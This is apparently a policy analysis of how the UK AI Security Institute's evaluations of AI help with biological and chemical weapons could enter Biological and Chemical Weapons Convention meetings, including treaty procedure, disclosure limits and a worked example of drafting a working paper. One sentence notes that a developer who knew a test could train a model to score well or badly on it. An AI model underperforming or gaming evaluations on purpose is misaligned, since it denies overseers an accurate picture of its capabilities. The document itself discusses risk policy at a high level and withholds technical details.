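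Some duplication is more likely. The lab's scientists will have to measure a model's ability in virology to find out whether it can help design a vaccine, and the institute measures much the same skill because it worries about weapons. Both will also want to hire virologists who understand AI, and there can't be many of them. The lab may be able to pay more because it won't be part of the civil service.

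It would make more sense for the institute and the Biosecurity Lab to share. The institute mentions in one of its adverts that it works with outside laboratories to check whether a computer model's predictions hold up in experiments. The Biosecurity Lab could become one of these partners if it has its own facilities or uses those of the national biosecurity centres. In return, the institute could warn the lab about dangerous uses of the tools it builds.

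The lab might also help the UK in BWC negotiations, where many countries care at least as much about access to peaceful biology as about weapons. British diplomats could offer help with detecting outbreaks while warning about AI misuse. But the lab's close links with companies might count against them. Matt Clifford, the former government adviser who criticised the abolition of DSIT, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and welcomed the lab on the company's behalf (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). A sceptical state could easily portray the lab's research as company advocacy.

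Reid saw the lab as part of a wider government strategy of creating AI institutions outside existing departments. This gives CPACC another group of experts to consult, which may not need ministers' permission to publish. The lab could publish a result that contradicts a British working paper a week before the meeting.

### Signs of contact between the institute and the counter-proliferation staff

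The institute's job adverts give the best view of whom its weapons specialists work with. *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, an AI Security Institute advert that closed on 6 September 2026, lists knowledge of the Biological Weapons Convention as desirable. It also says the team includes "long-standing CB [chemical and biological] policy specialists" who work closely with other policy teams across government. Some of them may well have come from the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre (CPACC), or at least know people there.

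The advert lists experience at Dstl, the Ministry of Defence, the health department, the UK Health Security Agency or "equivalent institutions" as useful. It does not name the Foreign Office, but some of CPACC's staff come from the Ministry of Defence, which is on the list. A note on benefits mentions people who join on secondment but not where they come from.

The virologist would also need Developed Vetting, the clearance for regular access to top-secret material. So would the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, who will write briefings to inform work across government. New members of the team should therefore be able to discuss a secret assessment with Dstl or CPACC. That removes one obstacle to checking results, although the institute's other staff may not have this clearance.

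The Foreign Office has one documented connection to the institute, as a fellow partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (Markson, 2024, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*). Kyle left the Foreign Office off his list of partners three months later, so his list did not reliably show who worked with whom. Because the laboratory focuses on cyber security, the Foreign Office's cyber staff are more likely to take part than the people who handle weapons treaties.

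Over the past year the UK gave papers on AI risks and on biosurveillance to the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The UK also proposed a G7 working group on biological weapons, which will consider advances in technology. The 2026 progress report lists both under the outcome that CPACC owns. British counter-proliferation officials have therefore already had to explain AI risks to other governments. They probably consulted the government's main experts on the subject, but the government has not said who supplied the evidence.

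None of these documents records a meeting, a joint paper or an exchange of staff between the institute and CPACC. That is weak evidence that they have no contact, because ministers warned in both progress reports that they could not disclose some of the work, and one would expect them to leave out contact about weapons. A parliamentary question to the Foreign Office would be an easy way to find out more. The lists of participants at treaty meetings would also show whether anyone from the institute had joined a UK delegation.

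### Whether the move shortens the route

The institute now shares a department with the Biological Security Coordination Unit and the National Security Secretariat. This should make it easier for the institute to get a finding onto the agenda of the directors general and to learn, before officials settle the UK's position, which subjects the UK plans to raise.

The time saved is probably modest. DSIT owned one of the strategy's outcomes, so its officials already had a reason to attend the quarterly meetings. A Cabinet Office official can hurry the slow parts of the process, but other officials still have to do them: Dstl checks the science, CPACC writes a text that every department can accept, and the Foreign Office runs the delegations.

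The move may even make agreement slightly harder. Departments let the Cabinet Office settle disputes partly because it has few interests of its own. If the institute thinks a result is alarming and Dstl doesn't, the officials trying to settle the disagreement will now work for the same department as the institute. The defence ministry might reasonably ask for someone else to review the evidence.

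Placing one of the institute's specialists in CPACC would probably shorten the route more than the move has. CPACC already takes staff from several departments, so this would need no new organisation. The specialist could explain the institute's tests to each new group of diplomats and tell the institute early what evidence they needed. The BWC's next review conference is in 2027, and if delegations settle most of their positions in advance, the specialist would need to start soon.

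## Where AI evidence can enter BWC and CWC meetings, and what the UK has said

The UK can tell other governments about an AI finding at almost any treaty meeting, because a state doesn't need permission to make a statement or submit a paper. Getting them to act on it is much harder. A single state can block a decision under the BWC, while CWC members can settle a dispute by voting.

### Six openings under the BWC

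The table runs from the opening with the least weight to the one with the most. Consensus means that no state formally objects.

| Opening | Who decides | Is consensus needed? | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side event | The hosts | No | Available |
| National statement | The state making it | No | Available |
| Working paper | The states submitting it | Not to submit it, but any proposal in it needs consensus | Available |
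| Working group on strengthening the convention | All members | Yes | Last scheduled session is 7 to 11 December |
| Science advisory mechanism | Still under negotiation | Yes to create it, disputed for what it does afterwards | Exists only as a draft |
| Review conference | All members | Yes, in practice | Due in 2027, dates not yet set |

A side event is a talk or panel held alongside a formal meeting. The hosts choose the subject and speakers, so one of the institute's scientists could explain a test there and take questions. Delegates can skip the event, and it doesn't commit anyone to anything. The Foreign Office has already used a side event to discuss AI. On 11 December 2025, it co-hosted one in Geneva with SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, on how new technologies could support the ban on biological weapons.

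UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran a similar briefing online with the BWC's support unit in November 2025 (*How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges*, UNIDIR, 2025). It covered what AI tools for designing molecules can do and how people might misuse them, which is close to the subject of the AI Security Institute's work on biological tools.

National statements and working papers carry more weight because they are made on a government's behalf and enter the official record. A statement usually has room for only a sentence or two on AI, but a working paper can run to several pages, enough to explain how a test worked and how uncertain the result is. In the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chair of the BWC Working Group proposed inviting states to submit papers on the risks and opportunities of new technology and on how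 they govern it at home.

Governments negotiate in the working group, which members set up at their last review conference, in 2022, to find ways of strengthening the convention under seven headings. The institute's evidence suits two of these, scientific developments and national implementation (the laws and controls each state adopts to carry out the treaty). The group can only make recommendations, and members must adopt its final report by consensus. The report then goes to the next review conference, or to a special conference if enough states ask for one. The UK, the United States and Russia are the convention's depositaries (the governments that look after its formal paperwork), so the UK would help to convene a special conference.

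Review conferences, held about every five years, review how the whole treaty is working and set the programme of meetings until the next conference. The members also meet for three days every December, but those meetings have achieved very little lately. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), the 2022 conference scheduled them only from 2023 to 2026. After this December, members have only the review conference and its preparatory meeting ahead of them, unless they call a special conference or agree a new programme.

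### The deadlock of 2025 and the last session

Richard Guthrie has followed BWC meetings for two decades, and his daily reports for CBW Events describe a negotiation that has repeatedly come close to failing. The working group's December 2024 session stopped abruptly the night before its last day, and the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, then gave the most furious speech Guthrie had seen in international diplomacy (CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024)).

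The group had hoped to finish in December 2025 but did not. When the session closed, delegates had just reached page 21 of Meyer's 29-page draft and had agreed on about half of the text, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Apart from some paperwork, they spent the whole last day on a proposed system for international cooperation and assistance in biology. Guthrie blamed Iran in particular for repeatedly reopening arguments in which no other delegation had supported it.

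SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* records that members again failed to agree on anything of substance at the annual meeting the following week. Since 2023, Russia had objected to the way observers, including non-governmental organisations, take part. Members couldn't adopt rules of procedure without Russia's agreement, and without rules they could do little more than set the next year's dates.

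The working group made modest progress at its February 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). At the start of the August session, diplomats objected in public to paragraphs they had accepted in private, and on the first afternoon Meyer sent everyone home to think about whether they wanted to be serious. He then divided the hardest subjects among small groups. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

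Agreement is further off than that percentage suggests. Delegates accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the whole report, and if they don't, no state is bound by what it agreed. The remaining text also includes some of the oldest disputes, such as whether importing countries should be able to challenge a refusal to export biological equipment to them. Only Russia and Iran had objected to the report's general direction, but either could block it because adoption requires consensus. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries agreed to work together more closely in several international bodies, including the BWC.

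The tenth session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, is the last scheduled (UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*). The annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December and must set the review conference's dates. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Guthrie found it hard to see what the 2027 conference could achieve without one, since many states would not pay for another four years of talks.

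A new paper on AI would probably get little attention at this December session. Delegates have five working days left, they are arguing over individual words, and some delegations have only one person in the room. A side event would suit the week better. The review conference is a more useful target, as governments will be deciding their positions for it over the coming months.

Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether to move to another forum if the talks fail. Guthrie suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons in war. The protocol would be poorly suited to the institute's findings, because scientific advice under it would mainly help people investigate an alleged attack. The institute studies whether a model makes it easier to prepare one.

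### The proposed science advisory mechanism

The working group's most important proposal for AI is a permanent mechanism to review science and advise member states. The BWC has no such mechanism now, so states have to rely on their own experts, if they have any.

The draft would create a Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee, and let them set up temporary specialist groups on single subjects. Governments would nominate the experts, but the experts would act as individuals and have to declare conflicts of interest. The UK could nominate one of the institute's virologists, for example, but couldn't tell them what to conclude. The virologist would probably have to declare that the institute depends on AI companies for access to their models.

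If the mechanism reported only every five years, evidence about AI would be out of date by the time anyone discussed it. Some states wanted annual reports, and others wanted the mechanism to report only to the five-yearly review conference. In August delegates provisionally agreed that the Review Group would report every year and that the review conference would receive a compilation.

The second is whether a report would need consensus. Meyer based the mechanism's reporting powers on those of the CWC's scientific board. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes delegates discussing in August 2025 what consensus should mean in the mechanism's reports. A year later, Meyer set aside the wider question of consensus in the new bodies because states disagreed so strongly about it. If every expert has to accept every sentence, an expert under pressure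 from their government could block a finding about AI. A report that recorded disagreement would be more useful, because governments could see who doubted the evidence and why.

Even with full agreement, the mechanism would have limited power. Speakers at a UNIDIR event agreed that it should be strictly advisory. According to a UN transcript of the August session, the draft would also have the review conference decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate. The mechanism would also have few staff. The support unit has four posts, one funded only until 2027, and the chair's 2025 draft proposed adding three to cover all of the unit's new duties.

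If the 2027 conference creates the mechanism, the mechanism's first annual report is very unlikely to appear before 2028. Meyer wants the conference to put parts of the working group's report into effect immediately, to avoid starting another process that would have to wait for the 2032 conference.

### The rehearsal in Trieste

Scientists have already tried out such a body, with AI as the subject. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 national academies, brought 38 people from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, for two days to act as the smaller expert committee. A larger online meeting in November 2023 had acted as the open group and narrowed down the questions. The organisers invited all the participants, and nobody could be quoted by name.

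The meeting began with three briefings. In one, Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham covered language models, biological design tools and laboratory automation. The participants then split into two groups, and each discussed how AI could help or harm international cooperation, and then how it could help or harm security.

The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes language models and biological design tools as highly relevant to the convention, and protein design as the most immediate concern because someone could use it to design toxins. It also stresses that AI produces digital output, and that turning a design into a weapon still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. It says there were no known reports of anyone attempting to develop a biological weapon with AI. It also records some people's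 worry that the attention given to AI would distract governments from older and more likely biological threats.

The participants made no formal recommendations, but they suggested that an advisory body could write a primer on AI for BWC members, make AI a standing item on its agenda, and set up a temporary working group that included virologists and AI specialists. The institute could contribute to all three, and the primer would be especially useful to the many delegations without an AI expert.

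The organisers considered the exercise a success, and it shows that scientists from very different countries can write a sensible joint report on AI in two days. One of the rapporteurs worked at the Pasteur Institute of Iran, whose government has been among the most difficult in the official talks. But the test was easy, because the participants discussed AI in general and didn't have to decide whether a particular government's result was right. They also had no recommendations to argue over, and no state had anything to lose. A British claim that a named American model helps beginners make a pathogen would be much harder to agree on.

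The Trieste report also shows how quickly such advice goes out of date. The participants said one limitation was that AI models could not reason their way to new research questions, though they expected this to matter less over time. A few months later, a model beat human experts on the institute's biology troubleshooting questions for the first time.

### The OPCW's three bodies

The OPCW already has a scientific advisory body of the kind that the BWC's members are still negotiating. The Director-General appoints the 25 experts on its Scientific Advisory Board from candidates nominated by states. They serve as individuals and advise the Director-General, who passes the advice on to governments. The Director-General can also set up temporary working groups under the board, and one on AI began work in 2025.

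That group is the natural first audience for a chemical finding from the institute. Its members can question the methods without turning the discussion into a negotiation, and their opinion would help the many governments that can't test an advanced model themselves. A British scientist on the board or the group wouldn't speak for the UK, so their support wouldn't commit the government and might carry more weight with other states.

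The Executive Council, the next body up, has 41 member states, meets several times a year and supervises the OPCW's staff. A decision on a matter of substance needs the votes of two-thirds of its members, or 28 states. The Conference of the States Parties, the highest body, meets every year and includes all 193 members. It tries to reach consensus, but if that fails it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

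Unlike BWC meetings, the CWC conference can act over a member's objection. In 2021 it voted by 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons, and Russia could not prevent it. A proposal to have the OPCW study AI misuse could also pass despite Russian opposition. On most technical subjects, though, the OPCW still looks for general agreement, and a proposal that barely won a vote might get little cooperation afterwards.

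Technical proposals can pass quickly at the OPCW. Its staff drafted a plan for a network of laboratories to analyse toxins from living things. The UK backed the plan at the Executive Council's meeting in October 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. By late November, British diplomats were welcoming the council's unanimous support.

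British officials also meet the OPCW's leaders informally. In October the Ministry of Defence and Dstl, whose laboratory at Porton Down tests samples for the OPCW, hosted a conference in London on destroying chemical weapons. Sabrina Dallafior, who became the OPCW's Director-General in July, and Dstl's chief executive gave opening speeches. The sessions covered chemical forensics and emerging technologies, according to the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*. The institute could brief the Director-General at such an event long before the UK had a formal paper ready.

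This year's conference of all OPCW members opened in The Hague on 23 November, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*). The next major opportunity to introduce AI evidence is the 2028 review conference, where members will consider changes to how the OPCW checks that states obey the treaty.

### What the UK has said about AI

Six UK statements on biological and chemical weapons or on new technology, made between November 2022 and November 2026, give a fair idea of the government's position. Two of them mention AI, but none cites the AI Security Institute.

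- **29 November 2022, BWC review conference.** Lillie, in *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, warned that rapid advances in science could increase the threat from people who misuse biotechnology. He called for a structured science review but did not mention AI.
- **13 December 2023, BWC annual meeting.** The UK government's *United Kingdom National Statement* (2023) listed "advancing technologies" with the pandemic, globalisation and climate change as causes of changing biological risk. It did not mention AI.
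- **2024, UN Security Council.** Woodward, in *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves*, named AI alongside engineering biology and said the risks grow when such technologies meet. Her example of AI misuse was disinformation. She mentioned the Bletchley summit, where Sunak announced the institute, but not the institute.
- **26 March 2025, 50th anniversary of the BWC.** Riley repeated the point that advances in science bring both benefits and threats, without mentioning AI.
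- **22 October 2025, UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.** Pareja (2025), in *Thematic Debate on Other Weapons of Mass Destruction*, discussed terrorists' interest in these weapons but did not mention AI.
- **23 November 2026, OPCW annual conference.** The UK said AI could help with peaceful chemistry and with checking that states obey the treaty, but might also alter what kind of threat chemical weapons pose and how common it is.

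The last of these is the clearest British statement on AI at either treaty's meetings. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the UK also asked members to use the time before the 2028 review conference to ensure that the OPCW's expertise and tools keep up. The UK gave no evidence for the warning, though it could have cited the institute's chemistry results, which had been public for almost a year.

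Timing and short speaking slots may explain why the UK's statements don't mention the institute. It didn't exist in 2022 and was about a month old at the BWC meeting of December 2023, so only four of the statements could realistically have cited it. All four were short, and the UK spent much of the 2026 statement on Russia, which it called the gravest threat to the convention. A diplomat with a few minutes to speak may reasonably put the use of chemical weapons in Ukraine ahead of an AI test result.

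The six statements are also only a sample, and they don't include working papers, where scientific detail is more likely to appear. A catalogue by CBW Events lists two UK papers, from August 2023 and August 2024, that give examples of recent scientific advances relevant to the BWC. Either could discuss AI, though neither has it in its title. Only the second could have used the institute's results, because the first came out before the institute existed. By August 2024 the institute had published far less than it has now, and the best evidence on chemistry and biology didn't come out until December 2025. The catalogue lists no later UK paper of this kind, but it is incomplete.

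Britain has been more active on AI outside the formal record, though it has focused mostly on AI's benefits. In November 2025 the Foreign Office paid for a closed workshop at SIPRI on how technologies including AI could strengthen the ban on biological weapons, and the side event in Geneva three weeks later had much the same theme. The institute, by contrast, mostly studies how AI could help someone break the ban.

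The UK gave its recent paper on AI risks to the Australia Group, a smaller export-control forum that does not include Russia. Diplomats may find it easier and safer to discuss AI misuse among countries that broadly trust each other.

### The American plan to verify the BWC with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI-based verification system to check whether states are keeping their promises. The following month American diplomats encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI.

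The idea surprised people who remembered that in 2001 the United States had rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the BWC, and the talks had collapsed.

Responding for the UK, Pareja welcomed Trump's remarks and agreed that the time was right for an effort to enforce the treaty, but did not mention the AI system, which was the new part of the remarks. The omission was probably deliberate. The UK has wanted stronger verification for years, and the government could support an American return to the subject without endorsing a technology that nobody had described in detail.

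Filippa Lentzos, an expert on biological weapons at King's College London, was also cautious. She argued that AI could help to spot unusual patterns in research, production and public information, but that it could add to declarations, consultation and inspections without replacing them. She wanted states to decide what verification is for before choosing the tools. In *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025), she also cited a study from her university and VERTIC, a London verification group, which concluded that no single measure can ensure that states comply.

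Her caution seems right, because whether the BWC bans biological work depends on its purpose. An AI system might detect that a laboratory has bought a large fermenter and stopped publishing, but the laboratory could be making a vaccine. The scientists in Trieste had identified the same problem a year and a half earlier. They thought AI could find patterns in secret purchases but probably couldn't determine intent, so someone would still have to ask questions. They also noted that AI tools are hard to validate and that their conclusions are hard to explain, and a government accused of breaking the treaty would certainly demand an explanation.

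The plan also needs states to agree on verification in general, which they haven't. The chair's 2025 draft would create a working group to develop verification measures, possibly legally binding ones, and to consider how new technology, which could include AI, affects them. But in August 2026 the United States itself questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft. It may want a voluntary system, or one that it runs with its allies. Without some duty on states to supply information, though, an AI system would have to rely on public information, where a secret weapons programme would try hard not to appear.

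If the plan goes ahead, the institute's red team could help by testing the verification tool, which would have little to do with uplift. The team looks for ways to make AI systems fail, and a state hiding a weapons programme would look for ways to make the tool fail. Pareja did not offer the institute's help, and testing the tool would be delicate because it would come from an American government that had recently delayed the institute's access to new models.

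### Whether the findings belong in these meetings

Both treaties give the UK good grounds for raising AI. Their review conferences have to take new scientific developments into account, and a machine that can troubleshoot a virology experiment is plainly one. Meyer evidently agrees, since he opened the August 2026 session by talking about reports that AI had designed viruses not seen in nature. He warned that technology might advance faster than governments can understand it and prevent its misuse.

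National implementation is an even stronger reason to bring AI evidence into these meetings, because both treaties already require states to control what private people do. If AI makes biological or chemical weapons easier to develop, a state may need new controls to meet that existing duty. The working group's 2025 draft encouraged states to update their oversight of technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and to encourage private laboratories to meet high security standards. It would be fairly natural to extend these measures to AI companies.

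The opposing view is that diplomats at these meetings negotiate the duties of states and argue about whether other states have broken them, whereas most of the institute's findings concern what a private person could do with a company's product. The treaties don't ban language models, which are neither pathogens nor shells. The participants in Trieste described AI as an enabling tool, "not a weapon component in the traditional sense", and thought this made it harder to tell what a research project was for.

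States can also discuss terrorism under UN Security Council resolution 1540, passed in 2004, which requires every state to stop non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. When Pareja raised terrorism in 2025, she pointed to that resolution and its committee instead of the BWC. The UK could take the institute's evidence there, but Russia and China are permanent members of the Security Council, so the politics would be no easier.

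The politics of technology transfer are a more serious objection. Many developing countries care about the BWC largely because it promises them access to peaceful biology, and they have complained for decades that richer countries use security as an excuse to refuse exports. A British paper recommending that companies restrict the biological abilities of their models would sound to them like one more refusal, and could make an already difficult negotiation worse. The scientists in Trieste also noted that controls on AI might limit international cooperation.

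On balance, the findings belong in BWC and CWC meetings as evidence for reviewing science and improving national controls, which both treaties allow for. They are a much weaker basis for new obligations between states, and are useless for accusing anyone of a violation. The argument about non-state misuse is also weaker than it seems, because states have a duty to control private people.

Some of the institute's results are also relevant to state programmes. For example, it helped with *ReproBAIT*, a study in which AI agents rebuilt biological tools from published papers. A government that can't buy a restricted tool might have an agent build a copy, which matters to every state that relies on export controls. Results about beginners are less relevant to state programmes, which can hire trained scientists.

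If the UK treated AI as a question of national implementation, a finding that a model gives dangerous help could look like criticism of how the United States controls its industry, because most of the models the institute tests belong to American companies. British diplomats would want American support for the paper, and the institute needs American cooperation to test the next model. Leaving out the models' names, as the institute did in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, could make this less awkward, but other governments would then find it even harder to check the result.

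## A worked example: preparing one finding for a treaty meeting

Suppose the UK decides to tell BWC members about the institute's main result on beginners in a working paper. Non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from its genetic material. No British working paper on this result is publicly known, so this one is hypothetical. In it, the UK would ask the 2027 review conference to have scientists review AI regularly and suggest that members check whether their national controls still work.

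The result suits this purpose better than a score on a question set because it compares people who had a model with people who didn't. It is already public, so officials can argue about how to present it instead of whether to reveal it. The obvious challenge is that Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit when novices did laboratory work with AI models, and a sceptical delegation will probably know about that trial.

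### What the UK cannot disclose

In February 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it aimed to publish "a select portion of our evaluation results" and to restrict anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security (AI Safety Institute, 2024). In a treaty paper, this restricts hazardous information, the developer's confidential information, and classified material from Dstl or the intelligence agencies.

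Sharing the 4.7 figure carries little risk, because nobody could use it to grow a virus. The danger is in explaining it. A delegate might ask which steps the internet group got wrong, which of those a model corrected, and how the markers recognised a workable protocol, and the answers would amount to a list of common mistakes and their corrections. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so the UK should give the procedure's name, which is already public, but no further details of the task.

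Anthropic made a similar choice about what to disclose when it reported misuse of its model Claude in September 2026. It named some of the viruses, including chikungunya and bird flu, and described the aims of the research, such as making a virus spread more easily. It withheld the biological techniques, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. It also withheld the names of institutions and countries, a step that would be just as important at a treaty meeting because naming a country could amount to an accusation.

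Another reason for the institute to keep its methods secret is that a developer who knew the test could presumably train a model to do well or badly on it.

Official guidance doesn't help much with these decisions. The UK government reported that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, recently updated its statement on research that people could misuse. That statement is for the people and organisations UK Research and Innovation funds. The government does not appear to have published any guidance on presenting AI test results to other states.

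Protecting the developer's confidential information is a separate problem. Companies give the institute access to unreleased models and sometimes share their own test results. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff use a code name for each main company and another for each pre-release test, and only people on a named list can see the material. A diplomat drafting a treaty paper would probably not be on that list. The institute's American counterpart works under similar agreements with developers. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased. A government that named one of those models in Geneva could reveal a company's plans.

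Classification is the hardest limit for outsiders to see. The government classifies information as official, secret or top secret, and the body that produced a document normally decides whether its classification can be lowered. Officials who make a damaging disclosure about defence or intelligence without authority can commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989. Even if the AI Security Institute's test result is public, the reason it matters may be secret. The institute has noted that working out how an AI capability could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular methods and attackers.

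For example, Dstl might have privately concluded that viral recovery is the step at which most would-be attackers fail. The UK couldn't say so, or imply it by picking this result out of dozens. The simplest protection is to use the published wording and give a public reason for choosing the result, such as that it is the institute's clearest comparison of people with and without access to a model.

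The Cabinet Office can bring the institute, Dstl and the agencies together to agree what to release, but it can't waive confidentiality on a company's behalf.

### Choosing what to say and whom to tell

Other governments would like to know which model the non-experts used, so that their scientists could test it and everyone could check whether it was still in use. AISI does name models in its cyber work. In spring 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it called one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. But companies can respond to a cyber result by repairing their software within days, and people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed as quickly. An attacker who learned the model's name would also know which one to use for help. AISI said its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was not meant to compare models or developers, so a company that the UK singled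 out in Geneva could fairly complain.

On balance, the UK should leave out the name and refer instead to leading models released by October 2025. It could tell close allies the name if the developer agreed.

The next decision is whether to give the number or only the direction of the result. The direction alone would be safe but would add nothing to the UK government's warning in July 2026 that advances in AI and other technologies were giving people greater access to the skills and knowledge for high-risk research.

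The number is more informative, but people will misquote it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models made it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert could write a workable protocol, and that the institute had tested this in a real laboratory. AISI had reported odds, which differ from probability. It had also tested only selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory, and did not report that anyone in the comparison had carried out their own. A specialist publication made both mistakes, so a delegate reading a short paper between meetings could make them too.

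The difference between odds and likelihood depends on how well the internet group did, which the institute has not published:

| Success with only the internet | Success with a model, if the odds are 4.7 times as high | Times as likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The UK should therefore ask the institute to release the two percentages, which delegates would find much easier to understand than an odds ratio. It should also ask for the number of participants, so that delegates don't have to estimate it from the confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If that is the usual 95% interval from a simple comparison of two equal groups, with one protocol per participant, its width implies about 260 people or more. That would be more than the 153 in the laboratory trial.

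Officials must then choose between publishing, briefing allies privately and withholding material. Publication is the only way to reach most of the more than 185 members of the BWC. Many have no AI specialist, and most do not belong to the smaller groups in which the UK briefs its allies.

In a private briefing, the UK can say more and hear frank criticism before it commits itself. It already does this in the Australia Group, where it has presented papers on AI risks. Over the past year, it also signed memorandums with the United States and Japan on life sciences research and countering biological threats. The AI Security Institute lists the US government and national security partners among the main recipients of its findings. But states outside these arrangements may suspect that the allies are settling policy among themselves, and some already resent Western export controls.

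Withholding a result makes sense if publication would help an attacker before anyone could respond, for instance while a newly discovered jailbreak still works. But if the UK keeps a result secret during what AISI calls the "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders recognising or expecting a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it, other governments lose time to prepare. The institute should therefore set a date for reconsidering any decision to withhold a result.

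For the hypothetical paper, the UK could divide the material like this:

| Material | What the UK could do |
|---|---|
| The 4.7 figure and its interval | Publish, as both are already public |
| The two percentages and the number of participants | Publish, if the institute agrees |
| The models' names | Tell close allies, if the developers agree |
| The marking scheme | Show it to a few outside scientists in confidence |
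| The steps at which a model helped most | Hold back |
| What Dstl or the agencies think of those steps | Hold back, or brief cleared allies if the owner agrees |

Anthropic has already shown confidential evidence to outsiders. SecureBio read the full chemical and biological section of the company's February 2026 risk report and published its own review. SecureBio called this the first review of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. The UK could similarly invite scientists from several regions, including one or two sceptical countries, to read the institute's methods and data. The scientists would publish only whether the evidence supported the claim.

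Finally, the UK has to decide whether to present the result as a government finding or as science for others to repeat. Ministers presented the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a government finding. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that "the UK has set out a clear, evidence-based view" of what advanced AI can do. A government finding has more political weight, and diplomats can attach a request to it. But anyone who questions its statistics is then contradicting the UK, which gives governments already quarrelling with the UK a reason to question them. The institute has been more modest about its work, and in 2024 it called its evaluations preliminary and subject to scientific limitations.

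Presenting the result as science would be better, provided that others can repeat it. The institute can't share the whole test, but it could design a version with a harmless procedure, models that anyone can use and a published marking scheme. The UK already funds projects to reduce biological threats in 52 countries and could pay laboratories in some of them to run this version. A harmless procedure might be a poor guide to a dangerous one, so the institute would have to check the substitute with experts. Even so, a matching result from a laboratory in Brazil or Kenya would probably persuade more delegates than another British study.

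The paper would have to be short. The UK government's December 2023 statement, which it submitted as a working paper in English only, was less than two pages long. Its December 2025 statement was one page, according to the CBW Events catalogue. The UK could make its request in a paper of about that length and attach the institute's methods as an annex under the scientists' names.

### Three ways to write the key sentence

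After a British diplomat reads out the key sentence, a delegate from another country might cite the laboratory trial, in which novices with AI models did no better than those with only the internet. The delegate might conclude that AI doesn't help beginners and that the meeting should move on.

Here is a sentence that overclaims:

> UK tests have proved that AI makes an untrained person five times more likely to create a deadly virus.

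The diplomat has no good reply, because the institute's participants wrote protocols and the UK would be claiming that they could make a virus. The UK would also have reported odds as likelihood and added the word "deadly", which the institute never used about this result. The delegate can make the UK look careless by citing the trial alone, and may then persuade others to doubt the accurate parts of the paper.

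A nervous drafter might go to the other extreme:

> Rapid advances in AI may bring both benefits and risks for the life sciences, and States Parties should continue to follow them closely.

The delegate can't contradict this sentence and doesn't need to, because even someone who believes that AI gives beginners no help could agree with it. Its main attraction is that every department would clear it easily, but the UK could have written it without testing any models.

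The third version states the result and its limits:

> In a UK study of AI models released by October 2025, the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for non-experts using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The study did not test whether they could carry out the plan, and a separate laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices.

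The paper already includes the delegate's objection. The diplomat can agree that the trial matters and explain that it measured something different. The wording is "no significant benefit" because the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

The delegate might still object, reasonably, that a written plan is a poor measure of danger. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that studies of uplift in biology have generally asked whether a model helps people develop hypothetical plans. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, pointed out in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that making a deadly agent is not as simple as putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. The UK should accept the objection and say that planning is one step among several.

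It can then use the reasons for the trial's result to argue for further review. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*, they found that the models often gave wrong advice, which suggests that the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Developers may be able to correct wrong advice more quickly than a beginner can learn to handle cells, so a trial with better models might not produce a null result.

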